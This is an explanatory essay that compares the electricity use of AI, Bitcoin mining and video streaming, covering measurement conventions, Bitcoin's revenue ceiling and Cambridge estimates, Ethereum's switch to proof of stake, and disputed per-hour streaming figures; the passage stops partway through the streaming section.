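# Energy use of AI compared with cryptocurrency mining and video streaming, and whether AI deserves special criticism

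## What is compared, and how electricity use is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI), Bitcoin mining and video streaming all rely on large numbers of computers that run day and night, and critics have accused each of wasting electricity. AI now draws most of the criticism. The climate writer Bill McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, blames rising American electricity rates on the Trump administration, which has backed new data centres (buildings of servers that store, process and send data for many users) while shutting down solar and wind power. AI's defenders compare it with the other two technologies. Andy Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, says a national debate about limiting YouTube for the sake of the climate would seem strange, and *Taking a closer look at AI’s supposed energy apocalypse* treats cryptocurrency mining as the clearer case of waste.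 On this view, critics have no good reason to single out AI, because streaming avoided lasting blame for its electricity use and Bitcoin survived the same criticism.

An AI company first trains a model in one very long computation, then runs the model each time someone sends a request, a step called inference. Bitcoin miners race through energy-intensive calculations for the right to add the next block of transactions to the currency's shared record, and the winner collects a reward. A streaming service such as Netflix stores video in data centres and sends it over the internet to viewers' screens.

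### Three waves of criticism

Bitcoin's electricity use drew attention first. Its price rose steeply during 2017, miners added machines, and newspapers began to compare the network's consumption with that of whole countries, sometimes including forecasts that proved wrong.

Streaming followed in 2019, when the Shift Project, a French think tank, published a high estimate of the emissions from online video. George Kamiya of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, responded with a much lower estimate in early 2020. The argument then largely died down, but Kamiya's estimate stayed in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) used it to convert the energy used by a ChatGPT query into seconds of Netflix.

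Criticism of AI's electricity use became common in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. For a time, Bitcoin still seemed to attract more blame. CoinDesk's opinion piece *Why AI's Energy Use Isn't Demonized Like Bitcoin's* (2024) assumed this was so and attributed it to AI's more obvious usefulness and to its other dangers, which made its electricity use seem minor.

An October 2025 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, found that 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel (AP-NORC, 2025). In the 2026 poll, summarised in EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate*, the figure for AI rose to 53%, and AI was the only one of the four to show a significant increase. These polls measure concern, which can rise faster or slower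 than energy use.

People worry about more than the climate. In the same 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about data centres' effect on electricity prices, and 57% about their effect on water supplies. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes communities opposing new data centres over both affordability and the environment.

### Power, energy and the world total

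Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up power and energy. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts (W). A device that draws one watt for one hour uses one watt-hour (Wh) of energy. A heater that draws 1,000 watts uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) in an hour and 24 kWh in a day.

| Unit of energy | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | 1 Wh | A 10-watt LED bulb for six minutes |
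| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 Wh | A 1,000-watt heater for an hour |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1,000 kWh | The same heater for about six weeks |
| Gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1 million kWh | The output of a 1-gigawatt power station in an hour |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 billion kWh | The output of the same station in about six weeks |

Developers usually describe data centres and mining sites by their power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), while annual statistics give energy in TWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW drawn all year comes to 8.76 TWh.

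Journalists often confuse power with energy. The Washington Examiner story *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, for example, describes one megawatt as roughly the "amount of energy" that 400 to 900 homes consume annually. A megawatt is a unit of power, so the comparison makes sense only if the megawatt is supplied continuously for a year. That comes to 8,760 MWh, or a little under 10 MWh for each of 900 homes.

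The conversion also requires knowing how much of its capacity a site uses on average. In June 2024, CoinDesk reported that the Bitcoin mining company Core Scientific had agreed to adapt some of its infrastructure to house AI chips for the cloud firm CoreWeave, in a deal for 200 MW. Running at full capacity, 200 MW would use about 1.75 TWh a year, and at half load it would use half that. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) describes two usual errors in alarming numbers, one of which is comparing a whole campus with a whole country without accounting for how much of the campus is running.

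World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 TWh, up 849 TWh (2.8%) from the year before, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, the annual survey by the energy think tank Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). One per cent of that total is about 318 TWh, close to the yearly demand of the United Kingdom. Critics of a technology that used this much could accurately say that it uses as much electricity as Britain, while defenders could call it one per cent of the world's electricity. Both describe the same quantity, so country comparisons should not count as separate evidence.

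### Which equipment a figure covers

When someone sends a question from a phone, the phone, the network equipment that carries the message (such as a router or mobile mast) and the data-centre server that works out the reply all use electricity. An analyst has to choose the system boundary, which is the list of equipment whose electricity a figure includes. If the phone uses 1 Wh during the exchange, the network 2 Wh and the server 3 Wh (invented numbers), then the correct total is 3 Wh for the server alone, 5 Wh for the server and network, or 6 Wh for all three.

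Analysts commonly count only the electricity used in data centres when they estimate AI's consumption. The estimates in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cover the servers that train and run models, plus cooling, lighting and other building services. They exclude the user's laptop or phone. To compare them fairly with a streaming estimate that includes the television, analysts need to either remove the television or add the user's device to the AI estimate.

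Respected totals also differ partly because they count different things. For 2025, the data-centre figure from the analytics company S&P Global is about 60% higher than the IEA's. S&P counts cryptocurrency mining and the IEA does not, which could explain up to two-thirds of the gap, based on Our World in Data's estimate of mining. Differences in method probably explain the rest. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how much of it operators use, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither publishes its full method, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate. But comparing Bitcoin's electricity use with S&P's total would count mining on both sides.

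A figure for a single chatbot request also depends on what is counted. In a shorter "cheat sheet" version of the essay, Masley says a full count of a request's emissions should include the chip's work on the answer, the chip's idle time between requests, cooling and other overhead, a share of the training, the manufacture of the chip, and the transmission of the answer. The list leaves out the user's own device. Published figures often cover only the first few items, so a reader who doesn't check what a figure includes can be off by a factor of two or more.

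Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the standard measure of how much energy a data centre uses for cooling and other overhead. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) defines it as the total energy the data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the computing equipment consumes 1,000 kWh and the cooling, power distribution and lighting consume another 200 kWh, the PUE is 1,200 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2. An analyst who knows only the computing equipment's consumption can multiply it by 1.2 to get the building's total.

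The correction can be small or large. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient "hyperscale" (very large) data centre and more than 30% in the less efficient ones that ordinary companies run for themselves. If cooling were the only overhead, those shares would mean PUEs of about 1.08 and 1.43, and the less efficient centre would need about a third more electricity for the same computing. PUE does not measure whether the computing is useful or whether the servers are doing any, so a hall of idle servers with good cooling can have a very low PUE.

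### Average and marginal use

Two careful people can give very different figures for the electricity used to stream one film, depending on how they count equipment that is always on, such as a home router. By Masley's arithmetic, a router draws about 6 watts, or 144 Wh a day, and it draws nearly the same whether the household is watching television or asleep. If the household moves 10 gigabytes of data on a quiet day and 20 on a busy one, dividing the router's electricity by the traffic gives 14.4 Wh per gigabyte on the quiet day and 7.2 Wh on the busy one, although the router used the same amount of electricity on both days.

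That division gives average use, which is the total shared among all users. Marginal use is the extra electricity that one more activity requires. Streaming one more film adds almost nothing to a router's electricity use.

Marginal use is the better guide for a person who wonders what watching a film tonight will change. It is a poor guide when millions of people make the same choice, because network companies build for the busiest hours, and enough extra traffic leads them to install more equipment that then runs around the clock. Average use is better for estimating streaming's total share of the network's electricity. It misleads people who treat it as a fixed amount of electricity per gigabyte and conclude that halving the traffic would halve the electricity use.

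With AI the gap is usually narrower, since a working chip draws far more power than an idle one, but averages cause other problems. The second common error Adolf describes is measuring one query on a half-idle server and multiplying by a billion users. A half-idle server's electricity is divided among few requests, so each one seems to use a lot. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, objects to the idea of an average prompt because it lumps together text, images and video, different models, and software agents that set off chains of further requests. Innes accepts that a single text query uses very little energy, but argues that "negligible" describes one prompt and not the billions that people send every day. This is a fair point, and it also applies to an hour of video.

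### Electricity, emissions and energy

The climate impact of electricity use depends on both the amount used and its carbon intensity, the greenhouse gases emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Fulghum and colleagues put the world average for 2025 at 458 grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh, down from 471 in 2024. CO2-equivalent converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet as much. The IEA gives 435 grams for 2025, but counts only carbon dioxide.

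Researchers commonly estimate the emissions from training an AI model by multiplying four numbers: the hours its graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) ran, the power each drew, the PUE and the carbon intensity of the local grid. For example, 10,000 GPU-hours at half a kilowatt each use 5,000 kWh at the chips, or 6,000 kWh for a building with a PUE of 1.2. At the world average carbon intensity, that produces about 2.7 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

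The carbon intensity of the grid can outweigh the other factors, so a model that uses more electricity can still emit less. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures for two older language models of nearly equal size, OPT and BLOOM. Training BLOOM took 433 MWh, a third more than the 324 MWh for OPT. Yet BLOOM's training emitted about 25 tonnes and OPT's about 70, because the grid used for BLOOM had an intensity of 57 grams per kWh, compared with 231 for OPT.

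Companies can report the emissions from their electricity use in two ways. Under "market-based" accounting, a company may buy renewable energy certificates and subtract the matching emissions from its total. "Location-based" accounting uses the emissions of the grid that supplied the building. The two methods can give very different results for the same data centre in the same year, even though its electricity use is the same, which is a good reason to compare electricity use before emissions.

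Electricity is also only part of the energy people use, since cars burn petrol and boilers burn gas directly. Our World in Data estimates that electricity makes up around a fifth of primary energy, which is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion. A technology that uses 1% of the world's electricity therefore uses roughly 0.2% of its primary energy. Writers who want a small number sometimes cite the share of primary energy, but the share of electricity is the relevant figure for arguments about power grids.

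All these measures usually leave out the energy used to extract metals and make chips, cryptocurrency mining machines and televisions. A 2021 review cited by Rottenberg and colleagues attributed about 30% of emissions from information and communication technology to extraction, manufacture and transport, and 70% to use. That split covers the whole sector and may not hold for AI, Bitcoin or streaming individually. Studies seldom follow equipment through its full life, mostly because manufacturers disclose too little about it. Statisticians record a chip factory's electricity use under industry, so it is included in the world total but rarely in figures for the activity that the chips serve.

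## Bitcoin mining and what sets its electricity use

No bank or company keeps Bitcoin's accounts. Thousands of computers each hold a copy of the ledger, and anyone may join, including people who want to cheat. The network therefore needs a way to settle which transactions come next, and it uses the miners' race, known as proof of work. Almost all the electricity goes into this race. Miners also validate the transactions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) notes, but an ordinary laptop could do that.

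### How proof of work operates

A miner gathers waiting transactions into a proposed block, adds an arbitrary number, and puts the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a random-looking number. The block is valid only if the output is below a target. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the target to an input that meets it, so the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Every try has the same tiny chance of success, however many have failed before.

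When a miner finds a valid block, the other computers confirm it with very little work, add it to their copies of the ledger and start on the next. The winner collects newly created bitcoins, called the block subsidy, and the fees that users attached to their transactions, while the other miners earn nothing for their guesses. Most miners join pools that share the winnings, which steadies their income but doesn't change the number of guesses. An attacker trying to rewrite the ledger would have to guess faster than all the honest miners together, so Bitcoin's supporters regard the electricity use as necessary for its security.

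The network's hashrate is the number of guesses it makes per second. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports a hashrate of 1,038.6 exahashes per second (EH/s) in late November 2026. One exahash is a billion billion guesses. At that rate, miners needed about 620,000 exahashes, on average, to find one block.

Bitcoin's software aims for a block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days, it compares the time they took with the target and changes the difficulty of the guessing in proportion. The 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026 took 13.0 days, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%. The previous batch took 15.4 days, so the difficulty fell by 9.13% after it. Extra machines therefore speed up the blocks for a couple of weeks at most. After that, they make the guessing harder without producing more bitcoins or faster payments.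 The number of payments in a block doesn't affect how much electricity miners use to win it.

### Why better machines do not lower the total

Suppose 100 miners each run one machine that draws 3 kilowatts and makes 100 trillion guesses a second. Each wins about 1% of the blocks. One miner then replaces its machine with a new model that makes 200 trillion guesses a second on the same 3 kilowatts, and its share rises to almost 2%. The other 99 now earn slightly less, which gives them a reason to buy the new model too. Once they all have it, each is back to about 1%. The network makes twice as many guesses and the difficulty has doubled, but the miners still draw 300 kilowatts in total.

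Miners could instead have halved their electricity use and kept making the same number of guesses. But a miner who switches off half their machines while other miners keep theirs running loses about half their income, so no miner wants to be the first to cut back.

Bitcoin's history follows this pattern. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) describes how miners started with the processors of ordinary computers and by October 2010 had adopted graphics chips, which were about six times as efficient. ASICs, chips built for this one calculation, reached miners in 2013. A leading machine of 2016 made 11.5 trillion guesses a second, and its 2022 successor made 140 trillion. Total electricity use still grew enormously. All mining from January 2009 to July 2010 used 4.74 MWh, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Blockchain Network Sustainability Index*.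 At the rate the centre estimates for December 2025, the network would use that much in less than a second.

Analysts measure a mining machine's efficiency in joules per trillion guesses (J/TH), so a lower figure is better. A joule is the energy used by one watt of power in one second. The average for machines in use improved by 24% in the year to June 2024, to 28.2 J/TH, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Electricity use rose by 17% over the same year, which implies that miners were making roughly 50% more guesses.

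### The revenue ceiling

If efficiency does not settle the total, money does. Miners cannot for long pay more for electricity than they earn, so the electricity they use in a year cannot for long exceed their yearly revenue divided by what they pay per unit:

yearly electricity ≤ yearly revenue ÷ cost per megawatt-hour

At one block every ten minutes, miners add about 52,560 blocks a year. Since the last cut in 2024, they have received a subsidy of 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about 164,250 bitcoins a year. BTC Mining Markets gives a price of $59,864 on 27 November 2026, at which a year's subsidy would be worth about $9.83 billion.

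The Cambridge report found that miners paid a median of $45 per MWh for electricity and $55.50 "all-in". The all-in figure appears to include all cash running costs per MWh, because electricity makes up more than 80% of those costs and $45 is 81% of $55.50. Dividing the $9.83 billion in revenue by $55.50 gives 177 TWh. Above that level, a typical miner's revenue would not cover its running costs. Dividing by $45 gives 219 TWh, the level at which electricity alone would use up all the revenue.

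The ceiling depends heavily on the bitcoin price, rising by about 3 TWh for each $1,000 increase at the all-in cost. The table's two quarterly averages come from the mining company Riot's results, as reported in 蕃新聞's Taiwanese news story *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026).

| Bitcoin price | Subsidy over a year | Ceiling at $55.50 per MWh | Ceiling at $45 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
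| $59,864 (27 November 2026) | $9.8 billion | 177 TWh | 219 TWh |
| $70,855 (average, third quarter of 2026) | $11.6 billion | 210 TWh | 259 TWh |
| $81,287 (29 October 2026) | $13.4 billion | 241 TWh | 297 TWh |
| $114,361 (average, third quarter of 2025) | $18.8 billion | 338 TWh | 417 TWh |

The ceiling at the all-in cost fell by more than 60 TWh in the four weeks to 27 November 2026. Actual consumption had no comparable fall, so the calculation is useful for estimating what miners can sustain over years but is a poor guide to their consumption in any one month.

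It also leaves out transaction fees. In late November 2026 they added only 0.61% to the subsidy, which would raise the ceiling by about 1 TWh. Fees should matter more in future, because the subsidy halves roughly every four years. The next halving, due in 2028, will cut the ceiling by almost half unless bitcoin's price or the fees rise enough to compensate.

Machine costs have the opposite effect, because a miner who expects to replace worn-out equipment cannot spend all the revenue on running existing machines. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin’s Chart Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Mining Electricity at 46%* (2026) describes a cost table that Buterin posted online, in which electricity accounts for 46% of the cost of mining. If that rough figure is right, miners who earn $9.83 billion a year could keep spending about $4.5 billion of it on electricity. At $45 per MWh, that would buy 100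 TWh, far less than they seem to use now.

The gap can last for years because miners have already paid for their machines. An owner does better to keep a machine running as long as its earnings cover its running costs, even if they will never repay the purchase. Riot produced 16% more bitcoins in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although the average price had fallen 38%. Each coin cost the company $39,265 to mine before depreciation, still well below the price. Electricity use also lags when prices rise, because manufacturers need time to make machines and miners need time to find sites and power.

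A company filing from the more profitable period shows how far below the ceiling miners can be. At the sites it owned, the American miner MARA spent $39,235 on energy for each bitcoin in the third quarter of 2025 and paid $0.04 per kWh, according to MARA's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025). That comes to about 980 MWh per coin. If every miner used as much, the network would have consumed about 161 TWh a year, less than half the ceiling at that quarter's price. (MARA rounds its power cost to the nearest cent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 143 to 184 TWh, and the company's machines may not be typical.)

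### How the Cambridge index works

Nobody meters the whole network. Miners work in many countries and few have to report their electricity use. But the hashrate is public, or nearly so, because anyone can infer it from the difficulty and the speed at which blocks arrive. If analysts knew how much electricity an average guess took, one multiplication would give the total:

power in gigawatts = hashrate in EH/s × efficiency in J/TH ÷ 1,000

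Outsiders cannot see how efficient miners' machines are. The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which journalists and officials cite widely, estimates their efficiency by working out which machines would be profitable to run. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the index starts from a list of more than 100 mining machines and their energy needs. It assumes that miners everywhere pay $0.05 per kWh, and each day it removes every machine whose electricity would cost more than the machine earns. In late November 2026, a miner making a thousand trillion guesses a second earned about $26 a day, fees included. At five cents per kWh, only machines that used less than about 22 joules per trillion guesses (J/TH) earned enough to cover their electricity.

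The index produces three estimates from the remaining machines. The lower bound assumes that every miner uses the most efficient model on the market and almost no electricity for cooling, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.01. The upper bound assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that still makes money, with a PUE of 1.20. The best guess assumes a mixture of machines and a PUE of 1.10. In that mixture, a new model gets full weight two months after its release, to allow for delivery, then loses a fifth of that weight each year until it drops out after five years.

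The bounds are far apart. With late November's hashrate and the 22 J/TH threshold, the upper bound would be close to 240 TWh a year. If the best machine on sale used 12 J/TH, an illustrative figure, the lower bound would be about 110 TWh. The upper bound is the revenue ceiling plus a fifth. A machine at the threshold earns just enough to pay for its electricity, and the index adds the fifth for cooling and other overheads, which are not part of the profit test.

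The best guess depends heavily on the assumed mix of machines, and Cambridge's earlier assumption was wrong. Until 2023, its index gave every profitable machine less than five years old an equal share of the hashrate. When the bitcoin price soared, old machines became profitable on paper, and the model counted them all as running again. For December 2017, it assumed most of the world's miners were using two series of machines from 2013 and 2014. The error mattered most in 2021, when mining was very lucrative and China's ban had left miners short of places to plug machines in. Neumueller points out that some new machines were sitting in warehouses, so miners were unlikely to have given scarce space to old ones.

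He checked the suspicion against trade data. American import records for March 2022 to March 2023, scaled up to the world, implied about 147 EH/s of new machines, while the network's hashrate grew by 131 EH/s. New equipment could therefore account for all the growth. Sales figures from the manufacturer Canaan also pointed to newer models. Cambridge changed the weights and cut its estimates from 104 TWh to 89 TWh for 2021 and from 105.3 TWh to 95.5 TWh for 2022. The revision counts in favour of the index's openness, but it also means that a careful university team's best guess was about a sixth too high in a year when many people were quoting it.

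### What miners reported

The Cambridge report of April 2025 instead surveyed 49 mining firms, which together ran 48% of the network's hashrate, about their machines, power sources and costs. Their machines averaged 28.2 J/TH in June 2024. The report's figures imply a network hashrate of about 557 EH/s at the time, which gives a power draw of 15.7 GW, or about 138 TWh over a year. That was 0.54% of the world's electricity use, according to the report. The surveyed efficiency was similar to the estimate from the index's model, which is a partly independent method.

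The firms got 52.4% of their electricity from low-carbon sources, with 42.6% from renewables, mainly hydropower and wind, and 9.8% from nuclear. Natural gas supplied 38.2% and coal 8.9%. The report estimates emissions of 39.8 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, or possibly 32.9 to 37.6 million under a more detailed analysis. The 39.8 million estimate equals about 288 grams per kWh, well below Ember's 2024 world average of 471.

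The University of Cambridge compared this mix with the centre's estimate for 2022, when coal supplied 36.6% and low-carbon sources 37.6%. Some of the shift is probably real, but an unknown part comes from a change of method. The earlier estimate relied on a map of where miners operated, while the survey relied on what firms reported about their own supply.

A bigger difficulty is that firms chose whether to answer. A miner with a hydropower contract has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about its environmental record than one that burns coal, and a publicly listed company is more used to disclosure than a private operator in a country where the government discourages mining. The Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, helped Cambridge reach respondents. The firms reported that 75.4% of their hashrate was in the United States. According to the report, this overstates the American share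 and understates Russia's.

According to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, the US Department of Energy estimated that all cryptocurrency in the country used about 50 TWh in 2024. A three-quarters share of 138 TWh would be 104 TWh, about twice that, so the estimate suggests the true share was nearer a third. The estimate is uncertain too, because American miners have no general duty to report.

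This bias affects emissions more than electricity. If the firms that did not answer used machines a fifth less efficient than the rest, the total would rise from 138 TWh to about 152. If they used electricity with the world's average carbon intensity, emissions would rise from about 40 million tonnes to 53 million, a third more. Neither assumption comes from data, so they show only that the 52.4% figure deserves less confidence than the 138 TWh figure.

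Cambridge has since presented preliminary results from a second survey. *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, a trade article in The Energy Mag written with the help of an AI agent, quotes Neumueller as telling a conference in Dallas that consumption was about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, up 38% in 18 months. Emissions had risen by 20%, to 48 million tonnes, and the low-carbon share had reached 59.4%, with hydropower now ahead of gas. He expected the full second edition later in 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December, so these figures rest on one secondhand account of a talk.

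The 190 TWh figure is an annualised rate, meaning what the network would use in a year if it kept running as it did in December 2025. It equals about 0.6% of world electricity demand in 2025. The respondents now made up slightly more than half of the hashrate, and they included more miners in Ethiopia, where a large new dam supplies the power. Adding Ethiopian firms to the sample would raise the hydropower share even if no miner had changed its supply. The rise from 52.4% to 59.4% therefore reflects both a change in the industry and a change in who answered.

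### The decline since late 2025

Bitcoin's hashrate has fallen since the period those figures describe. Daily hashrate estimates are unreliable because the number of blocks found in a day varies by about 8% through chance alone. Mining difficulty reflects an average over 2,016 blocks, which reduces that noise to about 2%. It also converts directly to hashrate, with a difficulty of 145.09 trillion corresponding to 1,038.6 EH/s.

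According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026), mining difficulty reached its record on 29 October 2025. That difficulty implies a hash rate of 1,116 EH/s, which is consistent with MARA's statement, reported in TipRanks' *MARA Holdings produces 736 Bitcoin in September*, that the network averaged 1,031 EH/s in September and was growing quickly. By mid-June 2026, difficulty was 20% below the record. Some accounts show a deeper fall. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), for example, gives 868 EH/s for late July, but short-term readings can easily vary by that much.

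Estimating electricity use from hashrate requires a figure for the machines' efficiency. The hashrate averaged about 1,066 EH/s around the turn of the year, according to data from Hashrate Index cited in Particle.news' *Bitcoin Mining Contracts as Global Hashrate Falls 5.8%*. If the network was then using 190 TWh a year, or 21.7 GW, its machines averaged about 20.3 J/TH. The last column of the table assumes that this efficiency never changed.

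| Date | Difficulty (trillion) | Implied hashrate | Yearly electricity at 20.3 J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 (record) | 155.97 | 1,116 EH/s | 199 TWh |
| Mid-June 2026 (low) | 124.93 | 894 EH/s | 159 TWh |
| 29 October 2026 | 148.36 | 1,062 EH/s | 189 TWh |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 | 965 EH/s | 172 TWh |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 | 1,039 EH/s | 185 TWh |

By late November 2026, the hashrate was 7% below its record, and by this rough estimate electricity use had fallen by the same proportion. The actual drop was probably larger, because when revenue falls, miners first switch off the machines that use the most electricity per guess. Hashrate Index reported that about 252 EH/s of older capacity shut down in early 2026, often machines that used more than 25 J/TH, while the total hashrate fell by only 62 EH/s. Newer machines must have replaced most of that capacity, and they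 would have used much less power.

If average efficiency kept improving at the pace implied for June 2024 to December 2025, it would have reached about 16.6 J/TH by late November, and the network would be using 151 TWh a year. Low revenue probably slowed miners' purchases of new machines, so actual use may be between 150 and 185 TWh a year.

The revenue ceiling is a check on the top of that range. At the price of 27 November it was 177 TWh, so a network using 185 TWh would lose money at typical running costs. Either the machines have improved, many miners pay less than the median, or some are operating at a loss and will stop if the price does not recover. Miners were earning $26 a day for each thousand trillion guesses a second, already below the $27.89 that Hashrate Index had called a record low earlier in the year. Several companies have also begun converting their sites to AI, which could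 make part of the decline permanent.

### Ethereum's change to proof of stake

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched from proof of work to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. Under proof of stake, participants called validators lock up coins as a deposit. The software picks one validator at random to propose each new block, with a chance that depends on the size of the deposit, and the others vote on whether the block is valid. A validator who cheats can lose part or all of the deposit.

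The deposit protects the network against attack, as electricity does in Bitcoin, because an attacker would have to buy and risk an enormous quantity of coins. A faster computer does not improve a validator's chance of being selected, so validators have no reason to run more machines than they need to follow the network.

Before the change, Ethereum drew about 2.4 GW, or 21 TWh a year. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) gives the latest figure as 7.87 GWh a year, or about 0.9 MW. That is a 99.96% reduction.

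Researchers can measure this network's electricity use more directly than Bitcoin's, because they don't have to infer which machines people own from which would be profitable. Each full participant, or node, is a computer that runs one program to process transactions and another to stay in agreement with the other nodes. The Cambridge team tested 20 combinations of these programs on two kinds of computer and measured the power at the wall socket. A small home machine drew a median of 18 watts, and a professional workstation drew 152. The team found about 8,522 nodes, roughly 36% on home equipment and 64% in data centres, and calculated a weighted average of 105 watts per node, or about 0.9 MW for the whole network.

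The weak point is the node count, which covers only the nodes that the researchers could find. But even with ten times as many nodes, the total would be under 80 GWh a year, less than half of one per cent of what Ethereum used before it abandoned proof of work. Ethereum's emissions are now about 2,370 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. Some of the old miners may have switched their graphics chips to smaller proof-of-work coins, which would offset part of the global saving. The revenue ceiling limits this offset, because income from mining those coins could pay for only so much electricity.

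Ethereum's developers had planned the switch from mining to deposits for years, and most users followed them. Bitcoin could in principle do the same, since anyone may propose a change to its software, and the change takes effect for whoever adopts it. But holders would have to accept that deposits protect the ledger as well as electricity does, which many deny, and miners would be left with warehouses full of ASICs that have almost no other use.

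## Video streaming and the disputed figures for an hour of viewing

Streaming video uses electricity in data centres, telecoms networks and the viewer's home, whereas Bitcoin miners use nearly all of theirs to run one kind of machine. A different party pays for the electricity at each stage of streaming, and nobody meters the total, so every figure for an hour of viewing is a sum of separate estimates. The best-known figures from 2019 and 2020 differed by a factor of 80.

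### From the data centre to the screen

A streaming company's data centre first encodes a film, compressing it into several versions that range from small files for phones to very large ones for 4K televisions. It does this once, however many people watch. The company then copies the files to delivery servers near its customers. When someone presses play, a nearby server sends the file over the internet provider's long-distance (core) network to the viewer's area, and a cable or mobile mast (the access network) carries it the last stretch. At home, a router passes it to the screen, sometimes through a set-top box or games console.

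The table shows the European average for 2020 from *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021), a study by the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy.

| Stage | Electricity per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and delivery servers | 1 Wh | 1% |
| Core and access networks | 20 Wh | 10% |
| Home router | 71 Wh | 38% |
| Set-top box or console | 10 Wh | 5% |
| Screen | 86 Wh | 46% |
| Total | 188 Wh | 100% |

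Data centres use so little energy because a delivery server does hardly any computing. The study attributes 71 Wh to the router, although it assumes that a router draws 10 watts, which is 10 Wh over an hour. The figure is higher because the Carbon Trust divided a router's electricity for the whole year by the data that passed through it. Video accounts for a lot of data, so this method also assigns each hour of viewing several hours of the router's idle time.

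The average assumes that 70% of viewing happens on televisions. *Étude de l'impact environnemental des usages audiovisuels en France* (2024), by the French broadcasting and telecoms regulators Arcom and Arcep, put an internet-connected television at 139.5 Wh an hour and measured 4.76 Wh for a phone playing YouTube. When a phone streams over a mobile connection, the network uses most of the electricity and the phone uses very little.

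A 2021 climate law required the French study, so it offers a check on research that streaming companies helped to fund. It covers all television, radio and online video in France, and counts manufacturing as well as electricity. Depending on the type of environmental impact, Arcom and Arcep attribute 72% to 90% to devices, 9% to 26% to networks and 1% to 3% to data centres.

### The 2019 figure and its correction

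In July 2019 the Shift Project, a think tank, estimated that online video had caused more than 300 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2018, about as much as France. That October, a journalist from the news agency AFP asked a Shift Project staff member about the impact of half an hour of video. The staff member used the think tank's spreadsheet to calculate on the spot that it emitted 1.6 kg of CO2, as much as driving 3.9 miles (6.3 km). The New York Post, CBC, Yahoo and others repeated the figure, often as a claim about Netflix. It implies that an hour of viewing uses 6.1 kWh, enough to run a 1,000-watt heater for six hours.

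Kamiya (2020), in *Factcheck*, traced most of the excess to a confusion of bits and bytes. The Shift Project had assumed that video arrives at 3 megabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so an hour of video at that speed comes to 1.35 gigabytes (GB). The spreadsheet used 3 megabytes per second instead, which gives 10.8 GB. It then multiplied the data by the electricity used per gigabyte, so the result was about eight times too high. The Shift Project corrected the mistake in June 2020, lowering the figure to about 0.78 kWh an hour.

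Kamiya also lowered his own estimate. In February 2020 he put a typical hour of Netflix at 0.12 to 0.24 kWh, and that November he reduced this to 0.077 kWh, or 36 grams of CO2, for 2019. The updated version of the IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) gives the same figures. The two sides' estimates still differed by a factor of ten.

### What caused the remaining gap

Neither the Shift Project nor Kamiya published a breakdown in exactly this form, but it can be closely reconstructed from their assumptions. For the Shift Project, multiplying 1.35 GB by 0.488 kWh per gigabyte gives about 660 Wh for networks. Kamiya's figures come from the shares he gives for each stage.

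| Stage | Shift Project, corrected | Kamiya, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | about 105 Wh | 4 Wh |
| Networks, including the router | about 660 Wh | 18 Wh |
| Viewing devices | about 14 Wh | 55 Wh |
| Total | about 780 Wh | 77 Wh |

The Shift Project's figure for devices was too low because it assumed that people watched half their video on phones and half on laptops, whereas Netflix reported that 70% of its viewing was on televisions. For data centres, the Shift Project used a general average, while Kamiya divided Netflix's reported electricity use by the hours its subscribers watched.

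Networks account for about nine-tenths of the gap. Kamiya says the Shift Project overestimated their electricity use about 50-fold, although the figures in the table suggest a ratio nearer 37. (Fifty times 18 Wh would be more than the Shift Project's corrected total for all stages.)

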